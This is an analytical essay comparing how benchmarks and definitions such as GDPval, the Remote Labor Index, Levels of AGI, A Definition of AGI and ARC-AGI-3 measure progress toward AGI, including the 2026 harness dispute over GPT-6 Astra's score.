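*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI developed, is an attempt to measure economic ability directly. The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks were digital, with tasks weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote. In another, a supervisor at a detective agency turns two investigators' notes into a report on an insurance claim.

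Other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human's, without labels, and typically spent over an hour on each comparison. Grok's work sometimes included the model's name, which could reveal that an AI had produced it. Any two graders agreed 71% of the time, so their judgments depend a fair amount on taste.

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought finished projects from freelancers, most of them on the platform Upwork, along with the client's brief and any files the client had supplied. The projects include an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and a set of floor plans. Three evaluators judged whether an AI's version of each project was at least as good as the freelancer's and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it, and the majority decided.

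| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public and served for the first comparisons | 240 |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a human | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Comparison group | An experienced professional | The freelancer who did the project |
| Graders | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
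| Best first result, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later top score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |

Both scores are the percentage of comparisons in which the AI's work was as good as the human's or better. Because ties count in the AI's favour, equal performance would score slightly above 50%. If 14% of comparisons end in a tie, two equally good professionals would each "win or tie" 57% of the time. The first GDPval result was therefore a little further from parity than it seems, while GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties, was clearly above it.

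In newer results from a version of GDPval run by the company Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5 has a chess-style Elo rating of 1861, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, explain that the original Artificial Analysis version compared models only with one another, so its ratings couldn't be converted into a success rate against people.

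### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Someone who knew only one of these scores might conclude that AI will soon do nearly all office work or that it can do almost no paid work, depending on which score they saw.

Much of the gap comes from differences in the kind of work tested. Over half of GDPval's tasks are research, and the answers are mostly text or office files, which language models handle well. Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening in a web viewer, so their projects include a lot of design, animation and sound. They excluded other categories, such as back-end programming, where the models might have done much better.

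Brand and Burnham also mention the length of the projects, but later results make this less convincing. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models were no less successful on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished some long coding jobs in minutes. On GDPval, by contrast, success fell as tasks got longer.

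The result probably also depends on what counts as one task, as it did in the invented economy. If an AI makes an advertisement with good pictures and an unusable soundtrack, the whole project fails, but a test that treated the pictures and the soundtrack as separate tasks would record one success and one failure. More than a third of early AI submissions to the Remote Labor Index were incomplete, including a video that lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

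Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from better test conditions. In the first round, the models had one hour per project and few programs. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. We can't tell how much of the improvement this explains. More time alone doesn't seem to have been enough, since Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer time limit and scored only about 4%.

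The choice of judge can also change the result a great deal. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, along with a malformed 3D model that was supposed to be the picture's source. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software, which is the sort of task AI systems are still bad at. The human evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time in the first round, but agreement is easy when almost everything fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to drop as the AI's work improves.

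### What neither test covers

A perfect score on both tests would still not meet the Charter's definition on a literal reading. Both leave out physical work and work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues. They also give the AI everything it needs to know at the start, while real employers' instructions are seldom as clear. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 had to work out for itself where to find the data and how to approach the problem, and its results got worse.

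Epoch AI, a research organisation, observes that AI matched professionals on GDPval soon after the test's release while the economic effects stayed small, and suggests that the test doesn't fully reflect the professionals' work. That is probably right, but slow economic effects are weak evidence for it, because electricity and computers also took years or decades to spread through the economy, as Patwardhan and colleagues note.

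Their figures on speed and cost are better evidence of how far a high score can be from replacing a worker. Judged by speed alone, GPT-5 far outperformed the professionals, finishing tasks about 90 times faster. But somebody has to check the result and redo the task if it isn't good enough, and checking took nearly two hours on average. When GPT-5 made one attempt and a professional redid the task if necessary, the whole process was only about 1.12 times as fast as having the professional do it from the start. With GPT-4o, which won only an eighth of its comparisons, the process was slower than having the professional work alone. These models needed checking that a highly autonomous system wouldn't need.

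### Did Claude Opus 4.5 meet the definition?

Around the end of 2025, AI policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra reports this in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence and disagrees. Like Todd, she says Opus 4.5 couldn't run a vending machine well, and she doesn't think better software around the model would have been enough. AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. In her view, this explains why they did badly on long, open-ended projects even when they beat experts at one-off tasks.

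The Charter requires only "most" work, so a system could fail at shopkeeping and still qualify, and the vending machine example doesn't refute Ball by itself. The point about learning and memory is much stronger because it affects most jobs. The score of about 4% on the Remote Labor Index also counts against Ball, at least for freelance projects of that kind.

But his claim isn't absurd if "most economically valuable work" means self-contained computer tasks with full instructions and a professional to compare against, because other models released within a few months of Opus 4.5 were matching or beating professionals on such tasks in GDPval. Opus 4.5 wasn't close if the phrase means whole jobs, including those of nurses and builders. Cotra isn't very interested in arguing over the word, which she thinks "practically begs to be watered down", and she prefers to forecast when AI systems could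 keep themselves going without people.

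## Scoring many abilities at once

Counts of paid tasks can miss abilities that most jobs depend on, such as learning and memory. Two groups of researchers have tried to define AGI so that a system needs a wide range of abilities, not just skill at a single task such as persuasion. Google DeepMind's definition grades a system on how well it does most tasks. A later definition, from a group led by the Center for AI Safety, divides human thinking into ten abilities and weights them equally.

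### Performance and breadth as separate scales

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI, including the Turing test and the one in OpenAI's Charter, before proposing their own. They concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, and should require the ability to learn new skills but not to do physical work. They thought a system that could do a job should count even if nobody uses it, since the law or public opinion may prevent its use. They also wanted several stages instead of a single threshold, like the official levels of automation for self-driving cars.

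Their scheme separates performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. Performance has five levels above "No AI":

| Level | Compared with | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Unskilled people | Equal or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent | Skilled adults | At least the 50th percentile |
| 3, Expert | Skilled adults | At least the 90th percentile |
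| 4, Virtuoso | Skilled adults | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Everyone | Better than all of them |

Each level has a narrow and a general form. The spelling and grammar checker Grammarly is Expert Narrow AI, and the Go program AlphaGo is Virtuoso Narrow AI. A system would have to reach the 90th percentile on most cognitive tasks to count as Expert AGI.

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question, such as adults who are literate and fluent in English when the task is writing in English. This can make even the Competent level very demanding. Hardly anyone could match the median lawyer at law, the median programmer at programming and the median translator at Finnish. If the tasks were mostly specialist ones, no single human would reach that level, but many people would if the tasks were things like writing a clear email. Morris and colleagues didn't list the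 tasks. They called their own placements approximate and said a clear classification would need a standard set of tests.

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made the chatbots Emerging AGI overall. Morris and colleagues also matched Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI was already here to level 1, and judged that OpenAI's definition fits level 4 better.

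In the persuasion experiments, AI's average effect was larger than that of the best individual persuader, so under this scheme the systems arguably deserve the label Virtuoso Narrow AI, or even Superhuman Narrow AI, for short text conversations. Their general rating stays the same, because persuasion is only one task among many.

### Narrow, general, or in between

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that this scheme grades performance finely but still treats every system as either narrow or general. They propose grading generality too, on five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

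The objection seems right. Suppose a program expertly translates, drafts contracts and answers tax questions, but can't interpret a picture or learn a new procedure. It does too much to be called narrow and too little to be called general, so it doesn't fit well in a table with only those two columns.

More columns wouldn't settle what "most tasks" means. Suppose there are ten tasks and "most" means at least six. One system is at the 99th percentile on five tasks and no better than an unskilled person on the other five. A second system is at the 50th percentile on six and at the unskilled level on four. The second is Competent AGI and the first only Emerging AGI, although the first is far better at half the tasks. If the first system reached the 99th percentile on one more task, it would rise three levels to Virtuoso AGI, even though it would still be no better than an unskilled person at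 four tasks.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a "well-educated adult". Its fixed list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of test results to see which abilities tend to go together. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is a co-author.

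The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow ones such as remembering a short list at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes one version with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than the body, so they leave out physical abilities such as movement and touch and group the rest under ten headings.

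Each heading is worth 10 points out of 100. The table gives an example test for each ability and the points that two OpenAI models earned.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top scores in advanced school exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
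| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a set of patterns | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answering questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil in a minute; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally; reading a clock | 0 | 4 |
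| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Responding as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed exam. Anyone can score a system on the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. Reaching a given score on an existing benchmark is usually necessary but not sufficient, and graders should reword questions in case a company has trained its model on them. This protects against memorized answers, but two honest graders can arrive at different totals. Aguilera Briones also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when somebody prompts it.

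The total is also less precise than it looks, because many points depend on crossing a threshold. On the pattern test, a system earns nothing below the human median, 1 point between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and 2 points at or above the 90th. In visual perception, a system earns 2 points for mastering one of five tasks and 4 for mastering all five, so mastering four earns no more than mastering one. GPT-5's 57 points therefore don't mean that it could do 57% of what an adult can do, or that 57% of the work of building AGI was finished.

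Only a score of 100 counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe that score as the level of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, rather than that of an ordinary graduate. They don't report how real adults would score. Full marks require competition-level geometry and a place in the top tenth on the pattern test, so most well-educated adults would presumably score below 100, even though the standard is named after them.

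In August 2026 the official website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Companies have released much stronger models since GPT-5, so its score of 57 is not a good estimate of what the best current system would score. GPT-5 also answered in an automatic mode that set how long the model thought.

### The score of a perfect persuader

None of the ten headings is persuasion, and none of the tests measures whether anybody changed their mind. Suppose a system could persuade anyone of anything and had no other ability. If we are generous, we can give it full marks for the parts of the test that persuasion draws on most directly:

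- 3 points for writing, where one task is an essay for or against remote work;
- 2 points for theory of mind, which means working out what other people know and believe;
- 1 point for thinking quickly of different ways to express an idea;
- 3 points for a natural voice and fluent spoken conversation.

That makes 9 points out of 100, or 6 if the system communicates only in text, as in the persuasion experiments. A written conversation requires reading, so we could add the other 7 points for reading and writing and 2 for reading and writing speed, but the total would still be only 18.

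The cap on each ability's score matters as much as the number of abilities on the list. A system that persuades twice as well as any human gets no more points for writing than one that writes a decent essay. GPT-5 already had full marks for writing and theory of mind, so a more persuasive but otherwise identical version would have scored almost no higher.

### How to combine the scores

Although extra skill above the cap earns nothing, the total can still hide a serious weakness. Suppose system A scores 60 out of 100 on all ten abilities, while system B scores 100 on six and 0 on four. Both average 60, but if B's zeros are in reasoning, working memory and the two kinds of long-term memory, it can't do much that we would call thinking.

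Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, criticises the plain average because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. He proposes a family of averages instead:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ controls how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When $p$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the result zero. When $p$ is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As $p$ falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's own measure is the average of $M_p$ as $p$ runs from −1 to 1.

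| Rule | System A | System B | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 60 | 60 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure | 60 | 16 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5's average is 58 here, not 57, because Fourati used an earlier total. The rule in Levels of AGI gives another result for the invented systems. If the scores are percentiles and "most" means six out of ten, A is Competent AGI. B is at the top of the human range on most tasks, so it would be Superhuman AGI unless it scored zero on an ability the scheme requires, such as learning new skills.

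GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean should be 0. The table has 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to avoid this. The results depend heavily on the size of that number. If we replaced the zero with 1 out of 100, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 and its score on his measure about 36 instead of 24. That choice would be no less reasonable, because the original test awards whole points out of ten and can't distinguish 0 from 1 out of 100.

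Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 instead of 0 on long-term memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its plain average rises by only 3 points, while its geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. The larger increase is reasonable if poor memory was limiting the other abilities, but much of it comes from the tiny number used in place of the zero.

As evidence for his measure, he notes that its 24% for GPT-5 is closer than the plain average of 58% to what versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult puzzle test (about 10% and 18%). He finds a similar match for GPT-4, which scored about 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems. This is weak support, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. An easier set of puzzles would have favored the plain average.

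The best scoring rule depends on how much the abilities depend on one another. Averaging mathematics and memory is misleading because skill at mathematics can't make up for a missing memory on a long project. But a poor ear for music doesn't affect an accountant's work. The choice of abilities matters much more under strict rules. If one of the ten is irrelevant, a low score on it can lower the plain average by at most 10 points, but a zero reduces the geometric mean to zero.

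Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated the criticism. They warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Only a total of 100 counts as AGI, so a system can't qualify by making up for a weak ability with a strong one. The plain average and Fourati's measure both reach 100 only when every ability does, so they can differ on how far a system is from AGI, but not on whether it has reached it.

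### Would another list give another answer?

These categories come from studies of people, and a machine's abilities may divide up differently. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only example of general intelligence we have, but they don't assume that human patterns carry over to machines. They treat pattern tests, which predict people's other abilities well, only as a measure of abstract reasoning in a machine. They give every ability the same weight because they don't know which ones matter most in AI.

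Even with equal weights, the score depends on how we divide the abilities. The version of the theory with 16 broad abilities treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while *A Definition of AGI* counts them as two. If we merged them and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would score 61 instead of 57. Selecting different abilities could change the score much more. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, so a definition limited to those three would have given it 97%.

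Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their weights are one choice among many and that the results depend on them. Aguilera Briones distinguishes the theory, which nobody designed to judge AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a result. Those decisions need to be disclosed even if the theory is sound. The weights are public, so anyone who dislikes them can recalculate the score with different ones. This is a great advantage over a definition that mentions "most tasks" without listing any, though it doesn't make the weights correct.

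### General systems that fail, and narrow ones that pass

A system could have general intelligence and still fail the test, as some people do. Someone who was born deaf could lose all 10 points for auditory processing and another 2 for auditory working memory, leaving at most 88, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors, but they give 2 points for how natural a system's voice sounds. They also acknowledge that the examples are in English and that some assume an American upbringing.

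The rules about tools could cause a more important error. To test long-term memory, the examiner starts a new session and turns off external tools such as internet search. Many AI systems compensate for poor memory by rereading a very long record of earlier work or by searching stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive, become unreliable when there is too much to take in, and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

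If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a long enough test should reveal the memory failure even with the tools switched on. If a system with a searchable diary could recall everything it needed after several weeks, quickly and at low cost, it would be hard to explain why that wasn't memory. The rule against tools also has exceptions, since examiners may leave search on for questions about current affairs, and Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a separate memory module that keeps adjusting the model. Testing a model without its tools is a good way to find out where a weakness lies, but someone deciding whether to use the system for a job needs to know what it can do with them.

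The score can also err in the opposite direction, because a system could score 100 and still lack something important. None of the tasks requires managing a project for a month, resisting a swindler or doing a particular job. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that they are defining human-level AI rather than AI that could run an economy, and that their score doesn't directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. This is a fair defence of the definition, but even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether AI could take over most jobs.

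### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, don't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. Their plan, which gives neither a level nor a total score, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. Persuasion would presumably be a small part of social cognition.

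Under the proposed method, AI systems and a large sample of people would take the same private tests, with the same instructions and the same access to tools. Independent auditors would check the tests and the results. The sample would represent adults who have finished secondary school, a group much closer to the general public than the "skilled adults" of the 2023 definition. The result would be a profile showing what percentage of the sample a system beats on each faculty.

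Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't reveal the separate parts and customers use them together. A model that can search its own saved notes could therefore do well on memory in their tests but score 0 on memory under *A Definition of AGI*. Burnell and colleagues concede that their approach makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

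Their plan sets no pass mark for AGI, but they describe what different profiles would mean. They write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match the abilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but it isn't the same half each time, since someone who is poor at planning may be excellent at reading other people. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a system just above the median on each would beat only the one person in a thousand or so who is below the median on all ten. People's abilities do tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but it would still be well below half. Because people's abilities are uneven, most people would also fail to beat the median on all ten, which makes it a much higher standard than "average" suggests.

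So far the plan's only profiles are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that many of the better existing tests are public, so models may have seen the answers. They are working with academics to build new tests.

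## Learning new tasks

Keeping a test's questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train the model on millions of similar questions. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, concluded that skill at a task known in advance is the wrong thing to measure. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and designed a set of puzzles to test it. The third version of that test was at the centre of the AGI claims of September 2026.

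### Skill that a developer can buy

According to Chollet, a developer can give a machine skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by adding training data. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions needed only days to find reliable ways to beat it. It had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

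With enough data, even a very simple program could play a game well without much intelligence. It could store a good move for every situation it has met and, in a new situation, use the move stored for the most similar one. This would stop working if the rules changed.

A human chess champion had to learn the game using an ability that also applies to many other tasks, but Deep Blue had no such ability. Chollet concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is learning new skills across a broad range of tasks. This rules out defining AGI by persuasion. The experiments showed how persuasive the models were, but not whether they could have learned to persuade from as much practice as a human gets.

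Leaving out most of the formal detail, Chollet's measure for a single task is roughly:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts the task, and experience is its practice at the task. The difficulty of generalising is how far the test differs from the practice. If the test only repeats the practice material, there is nothing to generalise, so even a perfect score does not count towards intelligence. If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same level in a new card game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 1,000, the first is much more intelligent by this measure. The full definition averages over a chosen range of tasks and gives more weight to the ones we value.

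Chollet doesn't claim that this is the only valid definition. He also thinks it is a mistake to aim for intelligence that works on every possible problem, because human intelligence doesn't. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. He therefore proposes comparing machines with people on tasks within the human range.

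Chollet's definition is less useful to somebody who only wants a job done, and he accepts that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. A company could in principle buy enough training data for every existing office job, and its system might then put millions of people out of work while scoring poorly on learning. The definition matters more when jobs change or when nobody has collected data on the task.

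### Two sets of puzzles and a set of games

We can hardly add up all the text a language model was trained on, so we can't put numbers into the formula. Chollet instead designed tasks for which that text shouldn't help. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, assumes only knowledge that people seem to be born with or acquire very early. People expect objects to keep existing and some things to pursue goals, and they understand small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles contain no words or familiar symbols.

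Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 has about three example pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, a diagonal line in the first grid of each pair continues in the second until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the matching second grid, choosing its size as well as its colours. Every cell must be correct, though Chollet allowed three tries.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A puzzle may require several steps or include symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to work out. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that people need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in the first version and about five minutes in the second. The foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests.

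ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a cell selector. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. One game is like a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover what the keys do, how the guards behave and what ends the level. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

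### How the games are scored

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, such as key presses, because a player who learns quickly shouldn't need many. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the foundation ranks those who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median as the human baseline. An AI's score on a level is:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the baseline and $a$ is the AI's number of actions. If the baseline is 20 and the AI needs 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which the foundation considered too generous for such an inefficient solution. The 1.15 limits the reward for being faster than people. (The paper gives the highest possible level score as 115%, although the formula as printed allows 132%.)

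Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. The score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels the AI completes, so finishing easy levels in very few actions doesn't make up for failing a hard one.

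This penalizes blind trial and error, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that neither the time nor the computation an AI spends on reasoning affects its score. An AI could work through a thousand possible moves before making one. That is consistent with Chollet's emphasis on experience, but it means that a perfect score doesn't show that the AI is an economical replacement for a person.

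### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The foundation tests the leading models on 55 "semi-private" games that it doesn't publish, though it has to send them to the companies' servers. The official scores rose very quickly in 2026:

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
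| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure uses a later version of the scoring rule, which replaced the second-best human player with the median one as the baseline.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, when run with the second harness and maximum reasoning. ARC Prize had expected that AI might need much more exploration than people even when it solved a game. It now finds that the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have learned how a game works.

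### What the second harness keeps

OpenAI had investigated the harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes it had written in its replies. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids.

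OpenAI changed two settings, and the Provider Adapter harness uses the same two features for Astra. It works like this:

1. The model receives a grid, reasons about it privately and chooses a move.
2. The harness keeps the reasoning together with the grid and the move.
3. On the next turn, the model gets the new grid along with this record, so it can continue a plan instead of working out the game again.
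4. When the record becomes too long, a summary replaces the older material. This is called compaction.
5. The model continues from the summary.

On the 25 public games, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to about a sixth. Astra's results varied with the amount of reasoning it was allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
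|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its reasoning in its replies, which this harness keeps. In the last row (96.7%), compaction probably accounts for much of the improvement, since a model with its reasoning turned off should have little private reasoning to preserve. But the foundation doesn't average over repeated runs, so small differences in this table may be due to chance.

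### Which score is fair?

The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same simple interface. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the models used different harnesses. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

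Harnesses in general also give good reason for suspicion, since an engineer can put the solution into the software. The foundation asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another. The Duke harness evidently contained strategies that suited some games and not others.

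That objection doesn't apply very well to the Provider Adapter. Remembering its own reasoning and summarising a long conversation help a model with almost any long task, and OpenAI already used both features in its products. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the adapter is proprietary and unavailable to rival developers. TNW says that any developer can use its features. Both claims may be right, since a developer can switch the features on for OpenAI's models but not for a rival's.

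The adapter also seems to bring the test closer to the conditions under which people played, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Someone who forgot all their reasoning after each key press and had to rely on a few notes would presumably play much worse. However, the adapter keeps a far more exact record than human memory does, and the testers had no scratch pad.

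ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, but it's not obvious why. A definition of AGI concerns a whole system, and nobody requires a person to manage without part of their brain. Todd argues that we don't have AGI until somebody has built the software around the model. Here somebody has built it, so it should count as part of the system. The 99.9% result is therefore better for judging whether an existing AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people, and the 62.7% result is better for judging how far Astra is ahead of other models.

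Other harnesses may produce similar results. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with the Strands Agents harness. Such a result is much more impressive on private games, because a program can get 100% on the public ones by replaying human moves.

### Do humans score 100%?

The foundation often contrasts AI with people, who can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%. These figures are compatible because the first is the share of games that people can solve, while the second is an average of individual testers' scores.

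The 100% is the share of games that people could solve, because the foundation included a game only if at least two testers had completed it on their first attempt. If ten people all tried the same ten games and a different pair succeeded at each one, all ten games would be solvable, but the average person would have solved only two.

The 48% is the average score for people, including those who failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, and its figures add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another. The average score can be higher than the success rate because people get credit for the levels they finish before giving up.

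The baseline leaves out everybody who failed the level. In the game that only 2 of 14 people completed, those two alone determined the baseline for the last level. An AI that scores near 100% has therefore matched typical *successful* players, who may be a small minority on the hardest levels.

momom2, a pseudonymous critic who estimated the human average at 40–80%, calls the contrast between people and AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measure to get a striking result. That seems too harsh, since the foundation published its rule and much of its data. But the comparison of 100% with less than 1% is misleading, because the first figure says whether anyone could finish a game and the second is a score for efficiency. On the same scale, the gap in March was more like 48% against 0.5%, which was striking enough.

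The human average might also have been higher if people had tried longer. Failed attempts typically lasted about six minutes, although testers had at least 20 minutes. They received at least $115 for the session but only $5 for each game they completed, so abandoning a difficult game made sense. An AI doesn't get bored in the same way, which is an advantage at work but doesn't clearly show that it learns more efficiently.

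Astra may have beaten the average person even with the Standard harness. It scored 62.7%, compared with 48% for the average person, but its score comes from the semi-private games and the human score apparently comes from the public ones. The foundation's paper describes its private games as significantly harder, while its current testing policy describes the public ones as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit the paper better, because it scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

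The second version of the test had the same ambiguity. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, but the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

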